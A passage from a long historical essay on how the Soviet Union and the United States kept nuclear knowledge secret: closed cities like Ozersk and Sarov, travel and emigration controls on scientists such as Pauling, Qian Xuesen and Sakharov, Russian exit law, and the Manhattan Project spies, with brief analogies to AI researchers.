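Controls extended well beyond the fence, into an outer zone where every resident needed a permit and state security kept out former criminals and others it distrusted. Outsiders could not stay overnight or pick mushrooms there. The zone around Ozersk was 25 kilometres deep and included two existing towns, whose colleges and sanatoriums attracted strangers. In 1948 the general in charge of security there, Ivan Tkachenko, asked the regional Communist Party to clear them out, and officials moved 18 schools and other institutions elsewhere.

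The cities did not appear on maps. Each took the name of a larger town some distance away, followed by a postal number. *Soviet Closed Cities* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017) reports that Arzamas-16 was originally called Arzamas-60, but officials worried that the number would reveal its distance in kilometres from Arzamas. A 1954 decree gave five of the settlements, including Ozersk, the legal status of cities and proper names, but the numbered names stayed in use until the early 1990s.

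Personal documents also gave false locations. Nadezhda Kutepova grew up in Ozersk, but her birth certificate and passport list her birthplace as Chelyabinsk. When she visited her grandmother each summer in the 1970s and 1980s, her parents told her never to say where she was from and to get away from anyone who asked, as she recalls in Gateway to Russia's *5 facts about closed towns in the USSR & Russia*.

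To work in a closed city, a person generally needed a recommendation from someone already in the programme and then had to pass a background investigation by state security (the KGB from 1954). Senior managers could not skip this step. In 1948 Boris Muzrukov, director of the Ozersk plutonium plant, approached a possible recruit before the investigation. Beria's committee summoned him to Moscow, reprimanded him and threatened to prosecute him if he did it again.

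New arrivals signed an agreement not to reveal the city's location or anything that might help someone find it, such as the names of nearby rivers and lakes. They could not make personal telephone calls outside the city, and censors read all their mail.

Relatives were subject to the same controls. One elderly woman needed signatures from the plant director, the head of the national atomic agency, and Tkachenko to leave Ozersk. In 1949 the Communist Party expelled a bathhouse cashier there, a widow with two children, because she had married a deported German and refused to leave him.

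At first residents could leave only on business, with rare exceptions for medical treatment or a family emergency. The security director approved every trip, and officers checked how long it lasted. By 1954 managers could let selected workers leave for a holiday or to study if the KGB agreed. Travellers still needed approval for their routes, and workers who stayed in the city for their holiday received a bonus of half a month's pay. In 1957 every resident got a pass to leave for one day at any time.

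Political change probably explains much of this relaxation. Stalin died in 1953, and the new leaders executed Beria later that year. Bukharin also notes that by 1957 the Soviet Union had a credible nuclear deterrent, so its leaders may have felt less need to hide the programme.

### Secrets inside the fence

Residents of closed cities had no automatic right to know what happened there. At Ozersk, only a few dozen people had access to all the workshops. Most workers had a pass for their own workplace and had to follow a fixed route to the gate. Someone who lost a pass could forfeit a bonus or the right to leave the city for two or three months.

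Managers kept production figures especially secret. Mikhail Gladyshev, who ran a plutonium purification shop at Ozersk, recalled that his staff sent plutonium to the next plant in a box without knowing how much it contained. Even after he became chief engineer, only the facility's director knew the production plan.

Code words hid the subject of the work, and they varied between sites. At Arzamas-16 neutrons were called "zero points", and elsewhere uranium might be called lead, tar or phosphorus. Doctors at the Urals plants had to record radiation sickness as a nervous disorder.

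Very few people knew about the whole weapons program. In 1949 Yakov Zeldovich, a leading theorist, advised the physicist Andrei Sakharov to learn no more than he needed, because Khariton had "taken on the burden of knowing it all".

Each institute had a security office, later called the First Department, that ran these controls day to day. Instructions issued in March 1948 required one in every Soviet enterprise, not only those in the nuclear programme. The office reported to the enterprise's director but also dealt directly with state security. In defence institutes its head was usually a deputy director who, according to *The materiality of secrets* (Siddiqi, 2023), in effect helped to manage the institute.

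The First Department handled documents at three levels: "secret", "absolutely secret" and "absolutely secret of special importance". Employees filled in a detailed questionnaire about their background and signed an oath of secrecy. Secret papers stayed in rooms with strong doors and barred windows. Typists worked on them in a separate office and had to hand in spoiled pages and the sheets that protected the typewriter roller at the end of the day. The instructions came with nearly 30 pages of forms for tracking all this.

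Siddiqi argues that officials ended up guarding documents more than the information in them. In September 1954 an engineer at a rocket institute near Moscow lost two copies of a report stamped secret. A commission found that the report contained nothing secret, but the institute kept searching for months, extended the search to at least three other institutes, and never found the copies.

A First Department could control written knowledge by counting and locking up the papers, but it could do little about what a designer remembered or knew how to do. The closed city relied on its fence, censors and informers to keep that knowledge from getting out.

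State security set up a special counterintelligence department for the atomic programme in November 1945, with regional units. Its officers listened to telephone calls and used informers to monitor private conversations. Khariton and other top scientists had bodyguards around the clock. Khariton later said that "Beria's people were everywhere", and Beria even had Kurchatov watched. Anyone who aroused concern might get a warning, lose their job or have to leave the city.

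A law of June 1947 made it a crime to disclose state secrets, and officials applied it harshly. In July 1948 they found a private notebook belonging to an Ozersk engineer, N. V. Yeroshkin, and arrested him. Investigators spent more than three months on the case but could not support the charge, and the notes turned out to have nothing to do with his work. A court still sentenced him to a year of corrective labour with a fifth of his pay withheld.

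### Prisoners and free staff

Prisoners built most of the cities, working near the scientists but under a separate and much harsher regime. In late 1947 more than 20,000 were working at Ozersk and about 10,000 at Sarov. Sakharov lived close to the Sarov camp from 1950 to 1953, and every morning he saw columns of prisoners pass his window, followed by guard dogs.

The prisoners who built the sites knew their locations, so state security tried not to release them soon. It avoided sending anyone to the sites who had a sentence under five years or less than three years left to serve. When the building work ended, prisoners went to remote camps at Vorkuta in the Arctic, and after their release to distant parts of the north or Central Asia. None of them could return to central Russia until 1955, when some were allowed to.

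Prisoners serving long sentences posed another danger. Sakharov describes a revolt in which about 50 prisoners, all former soldiers, escaped from the Sarov camp and troops hunted them down. Officials then replaced the men with very long sentences, who had nothing to lose, with men serving shorter ones, according to The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*.

The Soviet state also held some scientists and engineers as prisoners and made them work in their own fields in special prison laboratories, called *sharashki*. The designers at Arzamas-16, by contrast, earned salaries, lived with their families and had not been convicted of anything.

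The German and Austrian specialists who joined the Soviet programme after the war fell in between. State security gathered them at its own institutes, such as one at Sukhumi on the Black Sea, and kept them away from weapons work. Before they could go home, they had to spend two years away from secret work so that their knowledge would go out of date.

Even the free staff often had little choice about coming. Sakharov turned down invitations to join secret work in 1946 and 1947, but in 1948 "nobody bothered to ask my consent". The following year Beria personally called for his transfer to Arzamas-16, and he could not refuse, according to *Chapter 3. «The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*, an online history of his life. The state also assigned new graduates to the cities. Valsky's memoir *100 месяцев в Челябинске-40* (2005) describes one such posting to Ozersk from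 1953 to 1961.

### What residents got in return

The state paid well for this loss of freedom. In the foreword to Kuznetsov's *Закрытые города Урала* (2008), a history of the closed cities of the Urals, the historian V. N. Novoselov writes that pay was far higher than in other industries and that the cities received food at the same rates as Moscow. Prizes made some scientists millionaires. When Sakharov moved to Arzamas-16 in 1950, he received a very large salary and half of a comfortable cottage, while people in the surrounding villages lived in extreme poverty. After the 1953 hydrogen bomb test, the government also gave him a large cash prize, a car and a country house.

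Leading scientists benefited most. Some had flats in Moscow that they could visit, and Khariton had a private railway carriage from 1952, while ordinary engineers had to stay where they were. In some places the benefits came late. Ozersk started as a building site with poor housing and heavy drinking, and conditions improved only after Stalin's death. Its residents eventually owned two to twenty times as many cars and household appliances as the average Soviet citizen, but they lived beside a plant that dumped radioactive waste in the local river and had a major accident in 1957.

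Scientists could also speak more freely than most Soviet citizens. In 1948 a KGB general invited Sakharov to join the Communist Party. Sakharov refused and told him that he condemned the mass arrests of innocent people. Saying this could have ruined someone else, but the bomb programme needed him. After a naval newspaper attacked Einstein's theories as hostile to Marxism, eleven physicists, including several leading figures in the programme, wrote to Beria in 1952 that nuclear technology depended on those theories, and no purge of physics followed.

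These examples come from people the state could hardly replace, so they are little evidence of what a technician could risk. But the feeling of freedom seems to have been more widely shared. Nikolai Rabotnov, who lived in Ozersk, said that "within our barbed labyrinth, I inhaled the air of freedom".

### How the American towns differed

The United States also had secret, fenced towns where residents needed passes. They included Los Alamos, where the wartime restrictions resembled those at Arzamas-16, and Oak Ridge, the Tennessee town the Army built for its uranium plants. Oak Ridge reached about 75,000 people in 1945, close to the size of Sarov half a century later.

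The American restrictions on residents were milder and ended much sooner. After the war, the United States used its fences mainly to control who could enter, while the Soviet Union for years also used them to keep residents in. American scientists could resign, and many left Los Alamos for universities within months of Japan's surrender. Oak Ridge opened its gates in March 1949, when residents of Arzamas-16 still could not leave for a holiday. Los Alamos was removing its fences by the time Soviet residents received their day passes in 1957.

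### Why many residents wanted to keep the fence

Many residents came to like the fence, as they had at Los Alamos. The government polled the people of Ozersk in 1989 and 1999, and both times they chose to keep the city closed. Half of the nuclear scientists said they would leave if it opened, the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports.

Safety was a large part of the closed cities' appeal. Konstantin, a former resident, remembered his shock at first seeing a beggar, when he was six and visiting another city. The privileges also mattered, but they can't fully explain the appeal. By 1999 the Soviet supply system had collapsed and living standards in the cities had fallen sharply, yet Bukharin and colleagues found that residents still wanted the separation because it protected them from crime. Some were also proud that the state trusted them.

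The polls are weak evidence that people in general would accept such a life. State security had chosen the original residents and could expel those it distrusted, and many later residents had grown up there. By 1989 residents could come and go far more easily than in Stalin's time. Some of the first scientists at Arzamas-16 later said they had never meant to stay and had hoped to build the bomb and go home.

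Russia officially acknowledged the cities in 1992 and gave them a special legal status. In 2019 it still had 38 closed cities, including military ones. *8 Mysterious Closed Cities of the Soviet Union* (Gillham, 2026) reports that Sarov remains closed and that visitors need special permission. The city has had trouble attracting young people from Moscow, and Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, recruits from regional universities instead. The fence now mainly keeps outsiders out, and limits on residents' travel depend on the secrets they have had access to.

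## How did each state stop scientists from going abroad?

Many scientists with useful knowledge worked in ordinary cities rather than at fenced sites, so both states also used border controls to keep them in the country. Soviet citizens needed official permission to leave. Americans were free to leave in principle, but for much of the 1940s and 1950s they needed a passport to do so, and an official could stop them by not issuing one.

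### Passports and visas in the United States

For most of American history, citizens did not need a passport to go abroad. Congress required one during the First World War and again from 1941. In 1952 it let the president require one in any national emergency, and President Truman's emergency over the Korean War was still in force. The Secretary of State had wide discretion over passports, and Ruth Shipley, who ran the Passport Division from 1928 to 1955, used it freely.

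The best-known scientist Shipley refused was Linus Pauling, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Pauling was not a weapons scientist, but he had spoken against the hydrogen bomb and loyalty oaths, and had raised money to defend Sidney Weinbaum, whom a court convicted of perjury for denying that he had been a Communist. In January 1952 Pauling applied to go to London for a meeting about his work on proteins. She replied that the trip "would not be in the best interests of the United States", according to Oregon State University's *Proteins, Passports, and the Prize (1950-1954)*.

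Pauling missed the meeting. Albert Einstein and a US senator protested, and Pauling got a limited passport for England and France on his fourth attempt. He later recalled that officials had told him his anti-Communist statements were not strong enough. Months before the first refusal, Soviet chemists had attacked his theory of chemical bonds as hostile to Marxism.

The next year officials stopped Pauling mostly by delaying their decision. Pauling (1954) described the delay in a letter to the Secretary of State. He applied on 11 September 1953 to visit India and other countries, and wrote three times offering more information, but nobody replied. On 15 December, hours before his flight, the State Department telephoned to say it could not decide in time. He cancelled lectures in Athens and then in Jerusalem.

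On 22 December an official told Pauling that his application had failed and that he could appeal. Two days later the department told his lawyer that the refusal was only tentative, so he could not appeal. Pauling first heard the allegations against him on 29 December and answered them in an affidavit the next day. The department then said it would do nothing before 4 January, two days after the start of the congress he wanted to attend in India. He withdrew the application, and Shipley blamed him for not bringing his records to Washington.

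The US State Department refused Linus Pauling a passport again on 1 October 1954. After he won that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry, the department gave him one so that he could collect the prize. Nothing had happened to make him less of a security risk, so the department was probably trying to avoid embarrassment.

Foreign scientists had similar trouble getting into the United States. The Internal Security Act of 1950, usually called the McCarran Act, barred many people with past links to Communist organisations, and a second McCarran law in 1952 kept most of its restrictions. A committee of the Federation of American Scientists studied the effects, and *Science and Communication*, published in Physics Today in June 1952, summarised its findings. The committee thought that at least half of the foreign scientists who wanted to visit had some difficulty, as did perhaps 70 per cent of those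 from France. It knew of about 60 refusals or indefinite delays and guessed the true number was at least three times higher.

Applicants for a US visa had to list under oath every organisation they had belonged to in the previous fifteen years. Those who got a visa usually waited four months to more than a year, but conferences seldom sent invitations more than six months ahead. Time's *McCarran Curtain* reported that Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist whom the United States had trusted to work on its wartime bomb project, could not get a visa.

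Refusals later fell, partly because fewer people applied. Victor Weisskopf, the physicist who had presented the committee's report, said many foreign scientists would no longer put up with the delays and indignities, according to Time's *Dry Stream*.

Uilman reports in *McCarran Act Hits Science, Van Vleck Tells Physicists* that John Van Vleck, a Harvard physicist, told colleagues the United States would not have developed the atomic bomb or radar under such rules. His claim is hard to test, but European refugees did hold many of the leading posts at Los Alamos. However, the same rules might have kept out Klaus Fuchs, who had belonged to the German Communist Party, if he had answered the questions honestly.

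### The end of refusals for political belief

The artist Rockwell Kent and the psychiatrist Walter Briehl brought the case that ended passport refusals for political belief. Kent wanted to visit England and attend a peace meeting in Helsinki. The Passport Office told him he was a Communist and demanded a sworn statement about whether he had ever belonged to the party. Both men refused to give one.

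In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Congress had never authorised the Secretary of State to refuse passports over beliefs or associations. In the majority's view, the State Department had traditionally refused passports only over doubts about a person's citizenship or allegiance, or over unlawful conduct. Justice William Douglas wrote that the right to travel is part of the liberty that the Fifth Amendment protects, and that the passport's "crucial function today is control over exit", but the majority did not decide how far the Constitution limits such control.

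The dissenters replied that Congress had passed the travel laws to let officials stop journeys that endangered security, and that the department had refused passports to Communists after 1917. But by their own account, the department did not refuse anyone a passport for being a Communist between 1931 and the Second World War.

*Kent* would have protected Pauling, who was stopped from travelling because of his opinions, but it doesn't settle what the government may do about a scientist who knows secrets. Congress could also pass a more explicit law, although in 1964 the Supreme Court struck down one such law aimed at members of Communist organisations.

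### Qian Xuesen

The United States tried harder to keep Qian Xuesen, known in America as Tsien Hsue-shen, from leaving than it did with almost any other scientist, and few such efforts had worse results. Qian was a rocket scientist and did not design nuclear weapons.

Qian came to the United States from China as a student in 1935. He earned his doctorate at Caltech, helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory and worked on secret wartime projects. In 1945 the Army sent him to Germany, with the temporary rank of colonel, to question German rocket scientists. He became a permanent resident in 1947.

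On 6 June 1950 the Army withdrew Qian's clearance. Investigators believed that in the 1930s he had attended meetings of a Communist group in Pasadena, which Weinbaum had organised. Two weeks later he announced that he would resign from Caltech, and he prepared to go to China. Dan Kimball, then Under Secretary of the Navy, knew Qian and wanted him to stay.

A packing company then told customs officers that some of the papers in Qian's luggage had secrecy markings. Officials seized the luggage, and in September the immigration service arrested him and held him for two weeks. The papers turned out to contain nothing classified, and the material on atomic energy was mostly press cuttings.

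In April 1951 immigration officials ruled that Qian was subject to deportation, but also barred him from leaving Los Angeles County without permission. The government regarded him as an undesirable alien, but did not want a rocket expert to go to China while Chinese troops were fighting Americans in Korea. It hoped his knowledge would go out of date while he waited.

Qian lived under surveillance for the next four years, a period writers often call house arrest, but he went on teaching at Caltech and doing unclassified research. In 1954 he published *Engineering Cybernetics*, a textbook on control systems that became a standard work. The restrictions cut him off from current secret projects but did little to reduce his ability as an engineer and teacher.

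He was one of a small group of Chinese whom the government stopped from leaving. The Committee on Educational Interchange Policy's *Chinese Students in the United States, 1948-55* (1956) puts their number at about 150, all with skills that might have helped China. A historian writing for the Wilson Center puts it at roughly 175. In September 1951 officials took nine of them off a ship in Honolulu. But the same government paid all or part of the fare for about 930 of the 1,300 Chinese students who did leave.

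The Americans insisted that this was not a system of exit permits. In *Despatch 2 from Geneva*, Johnson (1955) recorded telling his Chinese counterpart that foreigners could buy a ticket and go, so the government had to issue individual orders to stop the few it wanted to keep. This limited the harm to a few people, but officials had to identify each one in advance. A government that wanted to stop important AI researchers from leaving in this way would have to judge which of many thousands mattered, and some might not yet have done the work that would make them important.

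The government had lifted the other orders by March 1955 and revoked Qian's on 3 August, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 678 to Geneva* (1955). American and Chinese diplomats had just begun talks in Geneva about each other's detained citizens, and China had just agreed to free eleven American airmen. Many people saw this as a swap, and the timing makes a bargain likely. Qian had certainly become useful in the negotiations. In a cable of 7 August, the Chinese Foreign Ministry (1955) told its ambassador that he should have been more forceful in disputing the American claim that no restrictions remained, and cited the use the ministry had made of Qian's case.

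According to the Nuclear Museum, Qian sailed in September and said he had no reason to come back. The following year he became head of China's new missile research institute. *Father of China's space tech program dies at 98* (Sanderson, 2009) credits him with leading the development of the country's first nuclear-armed ballistic missiles. China tested one with a live warhead in 1966.

Arms Control Wonk's *Qian Xuesen (1911-2009)* (2009) calls it grossly inaccurate to say that Qian led China's missile effort single-handedly. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union gave China missiles to copy and engineers to help. China would very probably have built missiles without Qian, but it had few people who could plan a whole rocket programme and train others to carry it out, so he probably saved it years.

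Kimball later called the affair "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Qian had spent fifteen years in the United States and announced his departure only after he lost his clearance, so the Army probably drove out a man who would otherwise have stayed, though he might eventually have gone back for his family. Holding him then kept him from China for five years, and China set up its missile institute only after he arrived, so the delay may have helped the United States. But it could last only as long as the government was willing to hold a man it had never convicted of a crime, and being held gave him a strong reason to help China.

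Li Hengde, a materials scientist whom the United States also stopped from leaving until 1954, later set up China's first programme in nuclear materials, at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Most of the others stayed in the United States. Only 39 of the detained Chinese had left by the end of 1955, and the Committee on Educational Interchange Policy suggests that some had never wanted to go. They could please the Chinese government by applying to leave, and rely on the Americans to refuse.

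### Permission to leave the Soviet Union

Soviet citizens needed an exit visa to go abroad. Scientists invited to a foreign conference first needed a favourable reference from their workplace and the local Communist Party, and then approval from state security. Most people who did secret work never went abroad. Those who went usually travelled in a delegation and gave their passports back when they returned.

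The Soviet Union sometimes let scientists who knew secrets travel abroad. Few people knew more Soviet secrets than Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb programme, but in April 1956 he accompanied the Soviet leaders to Britain and lectured on fusion at Harwell, the British atomic research centre. The state let him go because it trusted him and the visit was useful.

Emigration was much harder, and under Stalin almost nobody could leave for good. In 1971 the Soviet government began to let large numbers of Jews go to Israel, and more than 150,000 left during the decade. Those it refused became known as refuseniks. Many lost their jobs when they applied, and the police could then prosecute them for "parasitism", the offence of not working.

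Past access to secrets was a standard reason for refusal. Officials could easily use it because many ordinary jobs involved papers marked secret. They seldom explained which secrets they meant, and they could refuse the applicant's spouse and children on the same ground. They sometimes spoke of a wait of five or ten years, but no published law set a limit, and many people waited far longer. Vladimir Slepak, a radio engineer, applied in 1970 and left in 1987. He spent part of that time in Siberian exile for hanging a banner from his balcony asking to join his son in Israel.

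Naum Meiman was a mathematician who did calculations for the bomb programme until the mid-1950s. When he applied to emigrate in 1975, some twenty years later, officials refused because of what he knew. In January 1987 they let his wife Inna go to the United States for cancer treatment, but without him. She died there within weeks. Meiman left in 1988, aged 76. It's hard to believe that calculations for weapons of the early 1950s were still worth protecting by then.

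Refuseniks protested with petitions, hunger strikes and scientific seminars in their flats. The seminars also kept those without jobs in touch with research. In June 1970 one group tried to steal a small aircraft near Leningrad. Police arrested them before take-off, but their harsh sentences drew attention abroad and the government briefly relaxed its limits on emigration. In 1974 the US Congress made normal trade terms for the Soviet Union depend on free emigration. Western scientists campaigned for colleagues such as the physical chemist Benjamin Levich, who applied in 1972 and left in 1978.

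In one sense the controls affected everyone, since nobody could leave the Soviet Union without permission. Known refuseniks in the mid-1980s are usually estimated at about 11,000, but many people did not apply because they expected to be refused and to suffer for applying. There are no reliable figures for how many refusals were based on secrecy, or how many of those people had done weapons work. Emigration also depended on politics. About 51,000 Jews emigrated in 1979 and fewer than 1,000 in 1984, and the amount of secret knowledge in the country can't have changed that much in five years.

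### Andrei Sakharov

Sakharov lost his clearance in 1968 after his essay calling for intellectual freedom and cooperation with the West appeared abroad. He returned to ordinary physics research in Moscow and became the Soviet Union's best-known dissident.

In 1975 Andrei Sakharov won the Nobel Peace Prize. The Soviet government would not let him go to Oslo, saying he knew state secrets. His wife, Yelena Bonner, was already in Italy for eye treatment and accepted the prize for him.

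The government had some reason to worry about secrecy. Sakharov had known the design of Soviet thermonuclear weapons in detail, and that knowledge could still be sensitive after seven years. But nobody ever showed that he had revealed a technical secret, and he had spent years talking to foreign journalists in Moscow, so he could have given away a design without going to Norway. The government had a much stronger interest in keeping a famous critic from appearing in public abroad.

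In January 1980, after Sakharov condemned the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, police seized him on a Moscow street and flew him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. He lived in a flat with a guard at the door and no telephone, and agents stole his manuscripts. He went on hunger strike so that his wife, Elena Bonner, could have heart treatment abroad, and in 1985 the government let her go.

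In February 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, told a French newspaper that Sakharov still knew secrets of special importance and so could not go abroad. Sakharov had by then been out of the weapons programme for almost eighteen years. Gorbachev let him return to Moscow that December, and Sakharov made his first trip to the West in November 1988. Oppenheimer, by contrast, visited Japan six years after he lost his clearance.

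### From cooling-off to a time limit

The Soviet government had once used a more definite rule, requiring its German and Austrian specialists to spend two years away from secret work before leaving. Most went home in the mid-1950s, and Western intelligence officers questioned many of them.

A cooling-off period suits information that ages, such as production figures or plans, but works badly for a design that remains useful. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, had helped the Soviet Union develop a gas centrifuge for enriching uranium. He went home in 1956 without any notes, and between 1958 and 1960 he rebuilt the machine from memory at the University of Virginia. Two years had not made his knowledge obsolete, because the Soviet design was ahead of anything in the West.

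Russia later wrote travel restrictions into a general law. Its 1993 constitution gives everyone the right to leave, but the 1996 law on exit and entry lets the state restrict that right for people who have had access to the two highest levels of secret information and who accepted the restriction in their employment contract. The restriction can last up to five years from the person's last contact with such information. An interdepartmental commission can extend it to a total of up to ten years if the information is still secret. The president approves the commission's members under the Law on State Secrets. People can appeal to the commission or to a court.

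A physicist who last read such papers on 1 January 2020 could therefore leave on 1 January 2025 or, at the latest, 1 January 2030. Under the same rule, Meiman would have been free to leave by the mid-1960s, before he applied, and Sakharov by 1978. The limit is much better than Soviet practice, though ten years is still a large part of a scientist's career. The Russian Federation's exit law also requires applicants for a foreign-travel passport to list their jobs over the past ten years, so officials can check for secret work within the maximum period.

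Leonid Bartik, who had worked for a state company that developed rockets, challenged the law in *Bartik v. Russia* (2006) after officials refused him a passport to visit his sick father in Germany. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour, partly because he could have passed on what he knew without leaving Russia. That is a good argument about secrets, which anyone can now send in a message, but a weaker one about tacit knowledge, which is much harder to send. Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in 2022, so its scientists can't take newer cases to the court.

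Russia has tightened its controls since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2023 parliament debated new travel limits for people with access to secrets, with exceptions for medical treatment or the death of a close relative. Meduza's *State Duma considers banning Russians with access to state secrets from travel abroad* (2023) quotes the chairman of parliament's security committee as saying that more than 16,000 people with clearances had foreign assets or had relatives with foreign assets. The law that followed barred people with foreign property or bank accounts from secret work.

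From December 2023, anyone in Russia under a travel ban had to hand in their passport within five days or it would become invalid, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. In May 2024 the government ordered people with access to state secrets to tell the FSB, the main successor to the KGB, a month before any trip abroad (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Russians with access to state secrets ordered to notify FSB one month before going abroad*, 2024).

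Russian officials may need permission even for a holiday in a friendly country and have to write a report when they get back, and Kremlin staff can't leave Russia at all, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian officials face almost total foreign travel ban* (2025). The newspaper found no apparent legal basis for most of these restrictions.

Permission to travel does not protect scientists from prosecution afterwards. Dmitry Kolker, a laser physicist in Novosibirsk, had lectured in China. His family said the FSB had approved the lectures and sent an officer with him. In June 2022, while he was in hospital with advanced cancer, agents arrested him for treason. He died two days later.

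That summer the FSB also arrested Anatoly Maslov and Alexander Shiplyuk, who studied hypersonic flight at an institute in the same city. Courts sentenced Maslov to 14 years and Shiplyuk to 15 in 2024, and their colleague Valery Zvegintsev to 12.5 in 2025. Staff wrote in an open letter that the institute had checked the men's papers and talks and found nothing secret in them. The trials were closed, so outsiders can't judge the evidence, but several of these men seem to have faced charges over exchanges their own institutions had cleared. The maximum sentence for treason has been life since 2023.

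### Reporting a trip and asking permission

Russia's month of notice looks much like the American rule for people with clearances. But if an American agency objects, it can take away the person's clearance, and with it usually the job, while Russian officials can stop the person from leaving the country and can keep doing so for up to ten years after the secret work ends.

A duty to report travel abroad gives investigators a record to check against other evidence and a chance to warn the traveller. It is a small burden on honest people. A spy can lie about the purpose of a trip or pass documents at home, but a travel ban would not stop that either. Reporting does not stop someone from emigrating, because the duty ends when they resign.

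A state that requires scientists to get permission before going abroad can keep people with Qian's skills for as long as it enforces the rule. But the rule also holds people like Meiman, and officials who can refuse without giving reasons are likely to use that power against people they dislike. An AI company could require its staff to report foreign travel as a condition of employment, but only a state can stop them at the border, as China has begun to do.

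## Did the controls keep nuclear knowledge from spreading?

The American controls did not keep the design of the bomb from the Soviet Union. At least four Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos during the war, and a fifth worked at other Manhattan Project sites. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that General Groves's officers caught none of the spies at Los Alamos despite their surveillance.

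After the war, many scientists argued that the only real secret was that a bomb could work, and that Hiroshima had given it away. Wellerstein writes that Groves and other well-informed generals aimed only to make a bomb slower and more expensive for other countries to build. Controls that leaked could still do that, so the leaks don't settle whether the controls were worthwhile.

### How the spies got access

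Klaus Fuchs fled Germany for Britain in 1933. MI5, the British security service, received reports of his Communist past, but the British bomb project needed physicists, and he got a clearance in 1941. Two years later he joined the Manhattan Project as part of a British mission. Groves accepted a British assurance that security officers had cleared every member, and in 1944 a British officer advised against telling the Americans about Fuchs's politics. Groves had knowingly taken a similar risk with Oppenheimer, but the British took this one without telling him.

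Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence the most complete account of the plutonium bomb, and later some early work on the hydrogen bomb. Theodore Hall, a physicist who came to Los Alamos from Harvard at 18, also described the bomb's design. He decided to spy at 19, after months of working there. A background check can't find much about someone so young or detect a decision the person hasn't yet made.

David Greenglass, an Army machinist, had belonged to the Young Communist League. He passed rough sketches and descriptions of parts he had worked on to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg.

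George Koval was born in Iowa, but his family moved to the Soviet Union in 1932. After he studied chemistry in Moscow, Soviet military intelligence recruited him and sent him back to America. The US Army drafted him in 1943 and trained him for technical work, apparently without learning that he had lived in the Soviet Union. He monitored radiation at Oak Ridge and later at a plant in Dayton, Ohio, and reported to the Soviets on the production of nuclear materials, including polonium, which the first bombs needed.

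Compartmentalization limited what Greenglass could give away, because he understood little beyond his own task. It did much less to limit Fuchs, who worked on the central design problems, or Koval, whose safety duties took him into many buildings.

Surveillance failed partly because the spies mostly did their normal jobs. Soviet intelligence also used couriers so that scientists under surveillance did not have to meet Soviet officials, who were also being watched. Fuchs's courier was Harry Gold, an inconspicuous chemist from Philadelphia.

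### How investigators found them

Most of the exposures began with a Soviet mistake. Soviet intelligence officers encrypted their cables with one-time pads, sheets of random numbers that make a message unbreakable if the sender never reuses a sheet. In 1942 the Soviet makers of the pads duplicated some sheets. In a project known as Venona, American codebreakers eventually used the duplicates to read all or part of about 3,000 messages. The cables used code names, so investigators had to match details such as a spy's travels and relatives to a real person.

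In 1949 this work led them to Fuchs. MI5 could not use the decrypted messages in court, and its investigation found no other evidence, according to The National Archives in Britain. His conviction rested entirely on the confession he made over a series of interviews. A court sentenced him to 14 years in prison on 1 March 1950, as the British government's historians recount in *What's the Context?* (2020).

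Fuchs's case led the FBI to Gold, who confessed and led agents to Greenglass. Greenglass testified against Julius Rosenberg and his wife, Ethel, and the United States executed both in 1953.

The decrypted messages also identified Hall, but he did not confess. He had used a different courier, so Gold could not testify against him, and prosecutors never charged him. Koval left for Moscow in 1948, and the public learned of his spying only in 2007, when Russia gave him a posthumous award.

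The fourth spy at Los Alamos, an engineer called Oscar Seborer, stayed hidden even longer. Two historians named him in the CIA's journal about 70 years after he passed on information about the bomb, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

Even a low rate of vetting failures can let a secret out. Los Alamos had about 3,000 technical staff by 1945, so the four known spies amount to roughly one in 750. If each person independently had the same chance *p* of becoming a spy, the chance that none of the 3,000 did so would be (1 − *p*)^3000. For that to reach 50 per cent, *p* would have to be about one in 4,300, nearly six times lower than the known rate. The assumptions are crude, since Greenglass and Seborer both had relatives in Soviet networks, but the calculation shows how hard it is to protect a secret when any one of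 thousands of people could copy it.

### How much time the Soviet Union saved

The historian David Holloway thinks espionage saved the Soviet programme months or even years, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). The Federation of American Scientists' newsletter (FAS, 1994) mentions estimates of about two years. Other writers estimate that Fuchs alone saved the programme one to two years.

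The people who used the material disagreed about its value. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, wrote that it gave his researchers very important guidelines. Yuli Khariton, the chief designer, later said it had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because Soviet scientists had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Both could be right, since MacKenzie reports that the American design gave Soviet scientists the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel, but that they did not trust it enough to skip the checks.

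Saving time on design would also have sped up the Soviet bomb only if design was delaying it. Gordin argues in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that shortages of uranium and heavy industry slowed the Soviet programme most. A trust that Groves helped to run had secured 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. The first Soviet reactor for making plutonium did not start up until June 1948, 14 months before the first Soviet bomb test.

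If the plutonium was always going to be ready in mid-1949, and the design would have taken until mid-1950 without spies, then spying would have brought the test forward by one year, even if it had saved three years of design work. The spies also passed on information about making the material, but Wellerstein says Soviet engineers had to work out most of that themselves.

Perfect American security would probably have delayed the Soviet bomb by a year or two, but would not have prevented it. The delay could also have been less than a year, and there is no way to test the estimate. Groves would have considered a delay of a year or two valuable.

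### What A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands

The Soviet spies mainly passed on knowledge of how to use fissile material, which the Soviet Union still had to make. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took knowledge of how to make it. From 1972 to 1975 he worked at FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm. FDO was a contractor to the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in gas centrifuges.

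Khan had studied in the Netherlands and seemed settled there. He held only a limited clearance, but FDO gave him work that went beyond it. According to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005), Dutch intelligence began watching him soon after he started because he asked about technical matters unrelated to his job.

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and in September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. Later that year the Dutch partner asked him to translate documents on advanced German centrifuges, and he had unsupervised access to the documents for 16 days.

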